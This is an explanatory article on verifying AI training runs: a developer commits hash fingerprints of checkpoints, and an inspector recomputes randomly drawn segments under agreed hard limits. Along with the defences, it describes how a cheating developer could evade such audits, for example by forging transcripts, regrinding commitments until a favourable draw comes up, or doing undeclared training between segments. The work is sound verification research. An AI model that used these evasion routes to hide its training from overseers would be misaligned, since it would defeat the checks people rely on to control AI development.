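# Verifying AI training by recomputing steps from committed checkpoints

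## What a verifier checks when it recomputes training

Recomputation is a way to check a developer's account of how it trained an AI model. During training, the developer saves the full state of the run at agreed intervals and gives an inspector a short cryptographic fingerprint of each saved state. The inspector can later pick any stretch between two saved states, demand the data and settings used in it, and rerun it to see whether it ends in the state the developer reported. Rerunning a few stretches takes far less computation than repeating the whole run, and because the developer cannot know which ones the inspector will pick, a false record anywhere in the run could be caught.

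The literature calls the developer the prover and the inspector the verifier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) takes both terms from computer security and allows the verifier to be a government body or a third party. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, considers both a government overseeing companies on its own territory and states overseeing one another under an agreement. In each case, the prover is a covert adversary, a party that will cheat only if it expects to get away with it. Cankaya's 2026 working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, plans for the worst case, in which the two sides are hostile states with the best hackers in the world. The prover, a government together with all its companies, wants to break the agreement undetected, and the verifier wants to steal the prover's weights, code and data.

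On July 28, 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, such tools might be used to prove, among other things, that training follows agreed code and data. Amodo is building a pilot recomputation system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips.

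### The rules and the record

Shavit lists what a verifier could learn by monitoring a training run, and so what a rule could restrict. The list includes the total compute, in FLOP (floating-point arithmetic operations); properties of the data, such as whether a language model's training text contains code for cyberattacks; and properties of the method, such as the share of steps that used reinforcement learning. A rule can also combine these with test scores. For example, it could say that a model trained with more than X FLOP of reinforcement learning on code must not score above Y on benchmark Z.

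Recomputation tests the transcript, the prover's full record of the run: code, settings, data order and saved states. It doesn't test any of these rules directly, but if the transcript is true, the verifier can use it to check them by adding up the compute, searching the data for forbidden material and confirming that the code implements the declared method. This is why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes partial re-running as a way to verify practically all properties of a run. Someone still has to carry out these inspections, because a successful recomputation shows that the stated data trained the model but not whether anybody tampered with the data beforehand, as Berghoff (2020) points out in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*.

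How much detail a verifier needs depends on the rule being checked. Checking a limit on total compute requires the least, but Cankaya doubts that totals are enough against a government developing AI in secret, because they reveal little about what the compute was used for. Checking a rule about permitted data or methods requires a record of individual workloads.

### Steps, checkpoints and segments

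A training step is one update of the model's weights from one batch of data. Berghoff writes it as a function that takes the current weights and a batch and returns new weights, with the settings in the background. A slightly fuller version is

Sₜ₊₁ = T(Sₜ, Bₜ, M)

where Sₜ is the state of the run before the step, Bₜ the batch and M the code and settings. In the simplest form of training, T computes the gradient (the direction in which the model's error on the batch rises fastest) and moves every weight a small distance the other way.

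The function needs only the current state, not the history that led to it. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, express this by calling training a Markov process, and it is the property that makes spot checks possible at all. A verifier who holds the state at step 41,100 can compute step 41,101 without repeating any of the work before it, provided that the saved state is complete. A checkpoint in the sense that matters here therefore has to hold four things:

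- The weights themselves.
- The state of the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares for every weight. A verifier who restarted from the weights alone would take a different next step. Shavit mentions this in a footnote, since much of the literature says "weight checkpoints" for short.
- The state of the random-number generator. Many training programs randomly switch off parts of the network or alter the data as they go. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, whose image classifier trains on randomly flipped and cropped pictures, save the state of that process too.
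- The position in the data: how many steps the run has taken and which batch comes next.

The verifier recomputes a segment of training, which is the steps between two consecutive committed checkpoints. The rest of the transcript contains everything else needed for the recomputation. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose adding details of the software and hardware, so that the recomputation matches the original training as closely as possible.

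A verifier cannot check training by following the same recipe from scratch and comparing the finished models. Two runs that start from different random weights end at different parameters, and, as Nguyen and colleagues stress, both results are equally valid, so there is no single correct model to check against.

Repeating a whole training run can produce a model almost as different from the original as one trained independently, even when both runs start from the same weights. Jia and colleagues trained a small image classifier, ResNet-20, for 200 epochs (full passes through the data), then repeated the training with the same initial weights and the same batches in the same order. They divided the distance between the original and the repeat by the distance between two independently trained models. This ratio was about 0.96 for the whole run, but about 0.001 when they repeated single steps,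 each from its recorded starting point.

Recomputed training drifts from the original run because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware and its low-level software. Each step starts from the slightly wrong result of the step before, so the errors build up. Jia and colleagues show that the entropy of training, a measure of how many paths the run could take, grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the number of possible paths grows exponentially. Restarting from a recorded checkpoint resets the accumulated drift to zero. In their experiments, one checkpoint per epoch, or about every 390 steps, was enough to keep the gap well below that of a full repeat.

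### Where the method came from

Berghoff, of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, proposed checking transitions between checkpoints in May 2020. The proposal was meant to guard against poisoning, in which an attacker adds crafted examples to the training data to manipulate the model. It describes a complete check, which repeats all of training, and a partial check for cases where that takes too much computation or the prover does not want to disclose all its data. In the partial check, the prover stores intermediate checkpoints and puts them in a signed hash tree, along with the indices of the data used between them. The verifier chooses which transitions to recompute, and the prover must not know the choice beforehand. Berghoff treated the result of training as fully determined by the recorded information, so the result of a recomputed transition would have to match the stored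 checkpoint.

Proof-of-Learning came the following year and dropped that assumption. Jia and colleagues had two commercial problems in mind. The owner of a leaked model wants to prove having trained it, and a client who farms out training to strangers' computers wants to know that they did the work. The prover records the weights every k steps, along with the training settings, the indices of the data in each batch and signatures of those data. It encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it.

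The verifier first checks the run's starting weights. If the run started from scratch, these must look like a random draw from the declared distribution. If it built on an earlier model, it must come with a proof for that model too. Otherwise a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a random initialization. The verifier then recomputes selected segments of the run and accepts any result within a set distance of the recorded one. Jia and colleagues selected the segments with the largest weight changes in each epoch, reasoning that honest updates tend to be small and that a forger's shortcuts would cause large ones. Later researchers built forgeries that escape detection under this selection method, and Nguyen and colleagues select segments at random instead.

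Shavit applied the idea to law and arms control in 2023. The framework has three parts. Firmware on AI chips occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. The prover keeps a transcript of every training run, which can account for such a snapshot. Governments track the supply of chips so that nobody can train on a hidden stockpile. Recomputation is used in the second part, to check the prover's account of training against what the chips logged.

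Why not have the verifier rerun the whole thing? Shavit gives four reasons:

- The prover would probably refuse to reveal its data, weights and hyperparameters (the settings of the training procedure).
- The compute bill would be as large as that of the original run. A government that did this routinely, Choi and colleagues add, would spend as much compute on audits as all AI developers together spend on training.
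- Hardware noise would make the repeat diverge.
- Even an exact match could mislead, since the prover might construct a second transcript that reaches the same weights by another route.

Recomputing only segments of training takes less compute than repeating the whole run, and a tolerance for small differences accounts for noise in the results. To protect confidentiality, Shavit proposes running the check on a cluster of chips that both sides trust and that is cut off from outside networks. The prover opens its records there, and the verifier learns whether the check succeeded without seeing the raw data.

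The problem of false transcripts remained open, and it is harder in Shavit's scheme than in Proof-of-Learning. In Proof-of-Learning, the cheater is an outsider who has the finished weights but not the training record, and the scheme works if forging a record takes at least as much compute as training. Shavit's prover ran the training, has the true record and might be willing to use twice the compute to hide a violation.

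### One audit from start to finish

An illustrative run, with round figures that describe no actual model, shows the scale of these quantities. It trains a 1-trillion-parameter dense model (one that uses all its weights on every token, or piece of text) for 100,000 steps of 60 million tokens each. The run lasts 90 days, so each step takes about 78 seconds. By the usual rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a step requires 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the whole run 3.6 × 10²⁵. If each accelerator delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, the prover needs about 11,600 of them.

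The prover saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, which divides the run into 1,000 segments of about 2.2 hours. At 14 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint takes 14 terabytes. The 14 bytes could consist of 2 for the weight as the chips use it, 4 for a more precise master copy, and 4 for each of Adam's two running averages. The random-number state and the position in the data add very little.

The audit begins when the prover sends the verifier a fingerprint of each checkpoint, which commits the prover to the checkpoint's contents without revealing them. The provider in *OVIG* (2026) commits to all the saved states together after training ends, while Nguyen and colleagues have the prover commit at the end of every epoch. In both schemes, the verifier must receive the fingerprints before anyone knows which segments the verifier will recompute.

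The verifier then challenges the prover on a randomly drawn segment, say segment 412, which runs from step 41,100 to step 41,200. Nguyen and colleagues draw the segment using randomness that does not exist until after the commitment, such as the fingerprint of the next block in a public ledger. The prover must hand over both checkpoints, the batches between them and the settings, and the verifier checks that they match the committed fingerprints. In this example, the prover hands over 28 terabytes of checkpoints and 24 gigabytes of text (6 billion tokens at 4 bytes each).

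The verifier loads the first checkpoint and runs the 100 steps, which is a thousandth of the work in the original run. On a cluster with a tenth of the prover's accelerators, this would take nearly 22 hours at best.

To compare the recomputed end weights with the committed ones, Nguyen and colleagues divide the distance between them by the distance the recomputed weights moved over the segment. An honestly trained segment gives a ratio near 0. If the prover skipped the training and committed the same checkpoint twice, the ratio is exactly 1, because the committed end weights are still those from the start of the segment. The verifier sets a tolerance between these two values. In their tests, this check caught every run in which the prover had corrupted the gradients or labels throughout, since every segment the verifier could draw was corrupted. Their largest network had about 500,000 parameters,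 and the example model is 2 million times larger.

The verifier also needs a way to respond when a check fails. Cankaya describes the procedure for a single request to a finished model, but the same distinctions apply to training. If the prover cannot produce a record, or produces one that does not match its fingerprint, it has failed outright. Shavit likewise compares a refusal to cooperate to a refusal in a financial audit, which is itself a sign of guilt. A recomputation that does not match the committed result is more ambiguous, because the prover may have lied about the work or the settings, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. Even honest runs can fail. Nguyen and colleagues' spot check wrongly rejected about 3% of honest runs of their image classifier, whose computations do not repeat exactly on graphics chips. The check no longer deters cheating if a prover can blame every mismatch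 on a glitch, but the agreement will not last long if the verifier treats every glitch as a violation. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to settle in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive disclosures that reliably ends in a finding of either technical error or malice.

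## Committing to checkpoints before the audit

In the example audit, the prover sent its fingerprints before anyone drew segment 412. If the verifier had announced the segment first, the prover could have trained those 100 steps honestly, with a thousandth of the run's compute, and made up the other 999 segments. More generally, anyone who holds digital data can alter or fabricate it after learning what the auditor will inspect (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026, *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*).

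### Fingerprints and hash trees

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. The function is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output. With such a function, a prover who has sent the hash of a 14-terabyte checkpoint cannot later pass off a different checkpoint as the original, even if the two differ by a single bit. Cryptographers call this property binding.

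A commitment should also hide its contents, and a bare hash does this only if the contents are hard to guess. A trillion weights are too hard to guess, but a verifier could hash a public dataset and see whether the result matches. The usual remedy, which *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) applies to model weights, is to hash the data together with a secret random number, called a salt. Karamuk and colleagues give every item its own salt, so opening one item does not help anyone guess the others.

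A Merkle tree, or hash tree, combines many fingerprints into one. Take a short run with four checkpoints, C₀ to C₃, and write H for the hash function and | for joining two strings (leaving out the salts):

h₀ = H(C₀), h₁ = H(C₁), h₂ = H(C₂), h₃ = H(C₃)

h₀₁ = H(h₀ | h₁), h₂₃ = H(h₂ | h₃)

R = H(h₀₁ | h₂₃)

The prover sends the verifier only the root, R. If the verifier later asks for C₂, the prover sends C₂, h₃ and h₀₁. The verifier hashes C₂ to get h₂, joins h₂ to h₃ and hashes the pair to get h₂₃, then joins h₀₁ to h₂₃ and hashes again. If the result equals R, C₂ is the checkpoint the prover committed to, since a different checkpoint could produce R only through a hash collision. The verifier sees only hashes derived from the other three checkpoints.

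Doubling the number of checkpoints adds one fingerprint to this proof. The example run has 1,001 checkpoints, so a proof contains ten fingerprints, or 320 bytes. *OVIG* also hashes each checkpoint's position in the list along with its contents, which stops a prover from presenting the state at one step as the state at another.

### What the commitment has to cover

The prover can still choose anything the commitment leaves out after seeing the challenge. Berghoff and *OVIG* give similar lists of what to include. Together they come to:

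- The model's architecture, and the order in which the record stores its weights.
- The code and settings that define a training step, such as the loss function, optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size and numerical precision.
- The random seeds.
- The training data, as a numbered list with a fingerprint for each item.
- The total number of steps and checkpoints.
- For each checkpoint, the step number, the weights, the optimizer state, the random-number state and the data items in each batch up to the next checkpoint.

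If the commitment left out the optimizer state, a prover could invent running averages that push the weights toward whatever values it needed. Leaving out the data batches is just as dangerous. Choi and colleagues describe attacks in which a forger who knows the current weights constructs new data, or merely reorders existing data, to move the next update in a chosen direction.

Developers already save most of this state to recover from crashes. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a checkpoint for resuming training takes up 923 gigabytes, while the weights exported for use take up about 225. A commitment also has to specify details as small as number formats, which can affect training. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes checkpointing software that silently changed the number format of some optimizer settings on one copy of the model, which made that copy drift from the others.

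The prover should fix the data and the starting weights before training, and not merely before the audit. Otherwise it could look for a second, innocent-looking transcript that ends in the same model, the problem Shavit left open. Choi and colleagues propose deriving the random seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) | H(d₂) | … | H(dₐ) | r)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the data items, and r is a number the prover picks so that it can run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one item gives unrelated starting weights and an unrelated order, so a forger cannot tailor data to weights it doesn't yet know. The method needs the data to exist in advance. Choi and colleagues extend it to large datasets that arrive one after another, but not to reinforcement learning, where the model generates its training data as it goes.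 During reinforcement learning, a prover can still commit to the data as they appear, but it loses this protection against a transcript built backwards.

### Joining the segments into one run

A successful recomputation shows that a segment's starting state leads to its end state, but not where the starting state came from or what happened to the end state afterwards. For the segments to form one run, the first committed state must equal the declared starting state, each segment's end state must equal the next segment's starting state, and the last state must equal the model the prover delivers.

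Without the link to the declared start, the prover could begin from weights it had already trained on forbidden data, and every segment would still pass. Choi and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, it could declare the finished model as its starting point. Without the links between segments, it could do undeclared training between segments 411 and 412. Without the link to the delivered model, it could commit to a compliant run and deliver a different model. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol, as described, neither links the run to the delivered model nor requires continuity between segments.

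These checks take little compute because the verifier needs only the fingerprints. It can therefore check every link in the run even if it recomputes very few segments. *OVIG* commits to a single ordered list of states, in which each state ends one segment and starts the next, so the verifier doesn't need to compare neighbouring segments. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) fingerprint the state before and after every step, and their verifier compares adjacent records. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) similarly ties the proof of each step to hashes of the states before and after it. When a provider fine-tunes only some of a model's weights, *OVIG* also checks that the others are unchanged.

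A continuous record can still be false. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) makes this point about a scheme for checking a finished model's answers, where a sealed record can be internally consistent and still contain values that no honest computation would produce. But continuity does force any false transition into a segment that the verifier might choose to recompute. Choi and colleagues simulated a prover that joins two training runs, switching from one to the other after the ninth checkpoint. In a linked record, the switch becomes a segment, and the verifier would expose it only by recomputing that segment, because the prover really did train all the others. The links also don't reveal a run that the prover never declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses this gap with stored hashes of network traffic.

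### Drawing the segments

The simplest way to draw segments would be to use the root R as the seed. Anyone could check the result, but the prover could also compute it before sending R. The prover could then fabricate part of the record, commit to it, see which parts the draw selects, and start again if it selects a fabricated part. Lim and Yong measured this attack on GPT-2, a small language model, and each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. A training prover with a salted tree could work faster, since changing one salt and recomputing 11 short hashes gives a new root and therefore a new draw. If 300 of the 1,000 segments were false and the verifier drew ten, about one root in 36 would give a draw with no false segments.

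The draw therefore has to depend on something that did not exist when the prover committed. The verifier could pick a random number itself, which is enough if only the verifier needs convincing. But outsiders could not rule out collusion between the verifier and the prover, and the prover could not tell whether the verifier had chosen the number to select the segments it most wanted to see.

Two parties can also generate a random number together. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) describes a procedure in which each party publishes the hash of a secret random number, and then both reveal their numbers and combine them. Neither can choose the result, but whoever reveals second learns it first and can refuse to reveal their own number. An audit agreement would have to penalize that refusal, for example by counting it as a failed audit if the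 prover refuses.

Public randomness, such as the ledger block in Nguyen and colleagues' scheme, avoids the standoff. Karamuk and colleagues use drand, a network of independent operators who jointly publish a random value every three seconds. The operators cannot predict the value unless enough of them collude. The value published two rounds after the prover prepares its commitment determines the sample, and independent servers refuse commitments that arrive too late.

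Liu and Sharma derive the audit's random choices from a hash of the record, mixed with secret material that a protected program holds on the trainer's own machine. The fast version of their system is secure only if the trainer can't reverse-engineer that program. That may be a reasonable assumption for the research leaderboard they built it for, but it is a weak one against the state hackers in Cankaya's worst case.

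Even a perfectly random sample doesn't protect the audit if the prover can commit several times and show only the luckiest draw. Karamuk and colleagues work through a case with 1,000 items, ten of them bad, and a sample of 100. The prover escapes detection with probability 0.35 if it commits once and 0.88 if it can commit five times. Their remedy is to agree on a name for the commitment in advance and have the servers reject a second commitment under that name. After the draw, the verifier checks directly with the servers what they registered, so the prover cannot abandon a bad draw and blame a lost connection. However, a genuine server fault can also cause the prover to fail the audit. For training, the natural choice is the name of the run, which the prover would register before the run starts.

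### When to commit and what to keep

Committing once, at the end of the run, is simplest, and it lets the verifier draw steps to audit from the whole run. But until then the prover can rewrite any part of the record, knowing how the run turned out. The verifier also finds violations only after the model has been trained.

Committing at the end of each epoch, as in Nguyen and colleagues' scheme, shortens that window and lets the prover delete the segments that the verifier did not draw. But if the verifier announces a total of ten draws for the run, the prover then knows after the tenth that it can safely fabricate the rest. Nguyen and colleagues suggest giving every segment the same independent chance of selection, so that the prover cannot predict later draws from past ones. An epoch is also a poor unit for language models. Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run lasted just under one epoch, so it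 would have had a single commitment. In the 90-day example, each daily commitment would cover about 11 segments.

Liu and Sharma commit at every step. Each record contains a hash of the previous one, and the program signs each record with a key that it uses only once. To save time, they hash a compressed projection of the weights rather than the full weights. With a 2-billion-parameter model on two chips and replays of 1% of steps, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. Some changes to the weights would leave the projection the same, so it binds the prover less tightly than a full hash. Liu and Sharma argue that such changes must touch many weights at once, and in their reported tests they detected every attempt to optimize a model against the projection.

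The prover can hash full checkpoints frequently too if many machines share the work. In *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), one computer took about 15 seconds to hash about 96 gigabytes of weights and optimizer state from an 8-billion-parameter model. At that speed, one computer would need more than half an hour to hash the example's 14-terabyte checkpoint. If the prover's 11,600 accelerators sat in 1,450 servers, each server could hash its share in about 1.5 seconds, compared with 78 seconds for a training step. The Laguna developers already hash their weights periodically during training to confirm that all copies of the model are identical, and these checks led them to a machine that was silently miscalculating.

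Frequent commitments give the prover less time to falsify the training record, and their arrival times show the verifier roughly how long each segment took. Such commitments don't stop a prover that did its forbidden training beforehand, on undeclared chips, and releases a prepared false record on schedule.

A prover can commit to a state without keeping it. The example prover could fingerprint all 1,001 checkpoints but store only every tenth, cutting its storage by about 90%. If the verifier drew segment 412, the prover would load the stored state from step 41,000 and rerun 200 training steps to recover both ends of the segment, which would take its full cluster about 4.3 hours. In the worst case, it would have to rerun 900 steps, which would take 19.5 hours.

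This only works if the prover's training is bitwise reproducible. A verifier can allow small differences when it compares two sets of weights, but a one-bit difference in a single weight changes the hash, so an honest prover whose rerun is not exact can no longer open its commitment. Arun and colleagues control the order of arithmetic operations to prevent this. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) have the trainer log rounding decisions for the auditor to follow. A prover without such measures has to store every state it might need to open.

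The prover can also create denser checkpoints after a challenge. In *Verde*, two trainers who do the same job and disagree about the result rerun the disputed stretch with denser checkpoints, repeating this until they isolate a single step. With 20 checkpoints per round, each trainer repeats less than 6% of its training in total, and with 100, less than 1.1%. Choi and colleagues suggest that if a verifier lacks the compute to rerun a whole segment, the prover could retrain it with denser checkpoints and the verifier could check those instead.

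The original commitments still fix both ends of the segment, so a false segment must contain at least one false piece, no matter how many pieces the prover divides it into. But a lone verifier has no second trainer's record to compare against, so it doesn't know which piece is false. If the prover splits a false segment into ten equal pieces, only one of which is false, a verifier that recomputes one piece at random saves 90% of the work but has a 90% chance of missing the fraud.

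## Agreeing on checkpoint frequency and hard limits

A verifier cannot safely shorten a segment after challenging it, so the prover and verifier have to agree on segment length before the run. If the prover chose the length, it could save two checkpoints a month apart, and a verifier with a tenth of its hardware would need ten months to rerun the steps between them. The prover could also keep most segments short and lengthen only those in which it broke the rules. If the verifier chose, it would have little reason to limit the prover's storage use or delays to its training. Shavit warns that the most stringent inspections can make states less likely to comply, and that provers would accept a 1% overhead on training compute much more readily than a 20% overhead. Cankaya wants verification equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

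### What a shorter interval costs

If a run has N segments, the prover stores about N checkpoints, and the verifier spends 1/N of the run's compute on each challenge. Cutting the segment length by a factor of ten therefore makes each check ten times cheaper and the archive ten times larger. For the example run, with its 14-terabyte checkpoints and 78-second steps, the options look like this:

| Steps per segment | Training time per segment | Size of full archive | Time added by saving | Rerun on a tenth of the cluster |
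|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 seconds | 1,400 petabytes | 9% | 13 minutes |
| 10 | 13 minutes | 140 petabytes | 0.9% | 2.2 hours |
| 100 | 2.2 hours | 14 petabytes | 0.09% | 22 hours |
| 1,000 | 22 hours | 1.4 petabytes | 0.009% | 9 days |

The times for saving assume that training pauses while the cluster writes to storage at 2 terabytes per second, so each checkpoint takes 7 seconds. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* gives that speed for Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters. Hashing adds 1.5 seconds per checkpoint if training waits for it. The rerun times are best cases.

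Split across the prover's 1,450 servers, 14 petabytes is about 10 terabytes per server, and 140 petabytes is almost 100 terabytes per server. With a checkpoint at every step, each server would have to hold nearly a petabyte. A prover whose training is bitwise reproducible can reduce storage by committing to every checkpoint but keeping only some of them, so the agreement may need separate intervals for commitments and storage.

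Very short segments also waste the verifier's effort, since the prover would have to hand over the same 28 terabytes of checkpoints for only 78 seconds of training.

Rounding differences build up over more steps in longer segments, so Shavit makes the tolerance depend on the number of steps between checkpoints. A wider tolerance lets a dishonest prover push the weights further in a direction it chooses. The chance of catching a violation depends on both the segment length and the number of segments the verifier draws.

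### What developers already save

How often developers save checkpoints for crash recovery depends on how often their chips fail and how long each save takes. Epoch AI models the share of time a cluster loses as

L(t) = c/t + gλt/2

where t is the time between saves, c the time each save takes, g the number of chips and λ the failure rate of one chip. The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the work lost in crashes, since a crash falls on average halfway between two saves. The loss is smallest when t = √(2c/gλ).

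Meta's run used 16,384 H100 chips and had 419 failures in 54 days, or about one failure per chip every 50,000 hours. Epoch AI calculates that, with each save taking 2.5 seconds, the best interval between saves was 4 minutes and that saving and recovery together took 2.1% of the training time.

*Checkmate* (Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues) simulated the same run and arrived at a similar interval. Saving a checkpoint every 32 steps (two to four minutes) wasted the least compute, but still more than 300,000 chip-hours. Saving every 30 minutes wasted 1.7 million chip-hours, nearly all of it on repeating lost work. Saving at every step made each step 28% slower.

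By Epoch AI's formula, the example cluster would have a failure every 4.3 hours and should save a checkpoint slightly more often than every 8 minutes, or about every six steps. An audit interval of 100 steps, or even 10, therefore requires no extra pauses if the prover can also use its recovery checkpoints for audits.

An audit needs the whole series of checkpoints, while recovery needs only the latest good one, so a prover saving them just for recovery can overwrite the rest. Developers may also write recovery checkpoints to storage less often. Epoch AI describes copying them into the memory of other chips in the cluster, which would take 0.32 seconds instead of 2.5, and reports that Google DeepMind used a similar method for Gemini. Each new copy replaces the last, so a prover using this method would have to write its audit checkpoints separately.

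Bhardwaj and colleagues remove the pause. In their system, network switches copy the gradients that the training chips already exchange and send them to a separate "shadow" cluster of ordinary processors. This cluster updates its own copy of the model, which gives it a new checkpoint after every step. In a test with 12 training machines and 4 shadow machines, training ran about as fast as without checkpoints. For the Llama run, they estimate that the shadow cluster would use 166,000 machine-hours and cut the waste to 4,367 chip-hours. A prover could use such a system to commit at every step, but storing all those states would take 1,400 petabytes in the example. Storage is therefore the main obstacle to short segments, and 100 steps is a reasonable starting point for this run if the verifier can spend a day on each challenge.

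### Hard limits on a segment

Hard limits are agreed ceilings, and exceeding one is itself a violation. A breach is harder to dispute than a failed recomputation, because a clock, a file size or a simple sum is usually enough to show that a limit was exceeded. The example agreement could set seven hard limits.

Each segment can contain at most 100 steps, so that the verifier's cluster can rerun any segment it challenges and rounding differences stay within the tolerance. Without this limit, a prover could hide a violation in a segment too long to rerun. The prover sends the step number with each fingerprint, and the verifier checks the segment's length by subtracting consecutive step numbers. A prover that ran 130 steps and reported 100 would pass this check, but recomputing the segment would expose it, because 100 honest steps would not produce the committed state.

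Each segment may use at most 3.6 × 10²² FLOP. Without this limit, a prover could multiply its batch size by ten and make each segment take ten times as much compute to check, so the verifier could not plan how many challenges its cluster can handle. The verifier calculates the FLOP from the declared model and batch sizes, and recomputation tests whether those declarations are true.

Adding up the same figures over the run shows whether it stayed within a limit on total training compute. Many rules for advanced AI already use such totals, but *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) points out that enforcement relies on developers' own reports. A prover could also stay under a limit by reporting one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random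 weights that a known generator produces from a short seed.

The time between commitments may not exceed 2.2 hours plus a small margin. This limits how much other work the prover can do on the same chips. Without a time limit, the prover could suspend the declared run for a week, train a forbidden model and then resume, and every declared segment would still recompute correctly. To enforce the limit, the verifier records when each fingerprint arrives. In Cankaya's design, both sides keep this time themselves, because a timestamp from the monitoring device could carry hidden information in its last digits.

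At most 24 gigabytes of data may enter a segment. The limit covers everything the training program reads from outside, so the prover cannot label a large amount of other material as training data. Without the limit, the prover could bring in the results of an undeclared run, or hide forbidden data in more text than the verifier can inspect. Importing the weights of another trillion-parameter model, at 2 bytes per weight, would use up the allowance of 83 segments. For a challenged segment, the verifier measures the batches the prover hands over. For the others, it needs a measurement at the edge of the cluster, such as Cankaya's network taps, which copy the traffic and give the verifier only fingerprints of it. The taps may have to surround the entire training cluster, since the links inside carry far more traffic than the links to the outside.

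The saved state can be at most 14 terabytes, which limits how much data one segment can pass to the next. The verifier measures the checkpoints when the prover opens them. Without this limit, the prover could declare an unusual optimizer whose "state" had room for a second model or old training data. Larger checkpoints would also slow down every challenge.

The *retention period* requires the prover to keep checkpoints and data at least until an agreed date after the run. Without it, a prover could delete an incriminating segment and claim the deletion was routine. If the prover could delete each checkpoint after 30 days, it would hold about 4.7 petabytes at any time instead of 14. But Cankaya wants old records to remain open to challenge, because a verifier can re-examine them with better software, and a cheater would have to anticipate what that software might find. The verifier detects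 a breach when the prover cannot supply data that match a fingerprint. It can also request small random pieces of the archive from time to time to check that the archive still exists.

The prover has 24 hours to answer a challenge. A prover that stores every checkpoint needs little more than the time to copy 28 terabytes, about 37 minutes over a 100-gigabit link. One that stores every tenth checkpoint may need 19.5 hours to rebuild the missing ones. Lateness is measured by the verifier's clock, and the penalty for it has to be at least as severe as the penalty for being caught cheating. Without a deadline, the prover could stall indefinitely or search for invented data that happen to connect the two committed states. The 24-hour deadline limits that search to 11 segments' worth of compute on the full cluster. It does not restrict a prover that prepared its forgery before committing, so Shavit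 rates a protocol by the total time it takes to forge a transcript, regardless of when the prover does the work.

### Comparing declared compute with the clock

The verifier can combine the FLOP and time limits to estimate how much of the cluster's capacity the declared training used:

share used = F / (g × p × t)

Here F is the declared FLOP in a segment, g the number of chips, p the peak speed of one chip and t the time between commitments. If the example's 11,600 accelerators are H100s, each can do at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. In 2.16 hours, the cluster could do at most 8.9 × 10²² FLOP. The prover declares 3.6 × 10²², which is 40% of that maximum.

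Most of the other 60% is not available for secret work, because chips spend much of their time moving data and waiting for one another. Epoch AI assumes that large training runs reach 50% of the peak. At that level, the cluster could have done 4.5 × 10²² FLOP per segment, which is 8.6 × 10²¹ more than declared, or 8.6 × 10²⁴ more over the whole run. That slack is a quarter of the declared compute and more than three times what Shavit lists for PaLM, a large Google language model from 2022. On a cluster of this size, comparing totals could miss an entire smaller training run.

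The verifier can narrow the gap by timing the declared code on the same kind of chip and setting the time limit just above the measured time. This works less well if the prover declares a slow program but runs a faster one that does the same training, using the time saved for something else.

Exact recomputation may help here, because a different program usually rounds differently. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) tested this on trained models answering requests. Outputs were identical in every bit when the chip model, software versions, number format, division of work among chips and batch size stayed the same, except in a few programs that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Adding requests to a batch usually changed the rounding for those already in it, so an undeclared request could leave a trace. However, when the model processed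 whole prompts at once, that trace disappeared for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. Training also processes long texts at once, so undeclared work may leave no trace there either.

In the system overview, Cankaya proposes that the verifier simulate the cluster's memory, data movement and computation, then compare the result with the gradients or tokens the cluster produced. This could reveal idle capacity that a FLOP count misses, but Cankaya gives no measurements of how much would still go undetected.

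### Limits too small for a training run

Limits on declared training do not cover chips that the prover says are only running finished models for customers. Reuter and colleagues (2026) propose limits on this other work in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*. They call a workload compartmentalized if it divides into separate units, each with a small input, a small output and little compute. They argue that running a finished model is naturally compartmentalized and that training a frontier model cannot be.

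The prover first commits to a fixed set of weights and code. It then sorts the recorded network traffic into pairs of inputs and outputs, and the verifier picks pairs at random. A rerun must reproduce each picked output from the fixed model and the paired input alone, within the compute limit. The verifier needs to know the sizes, the compute used and whether the fingerprints match, but not the model or the customers' requests.

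The argument depends on a training run being much larger than a single request. Suppose the limits allow the example's trillion-parameter model to process a request of one million tokens. The request takes up 4 megabytes, and processing it takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The full training run processes 6 million times as much text and uses 18 million times as much compute, so it cannot fit within the limits for one unit.

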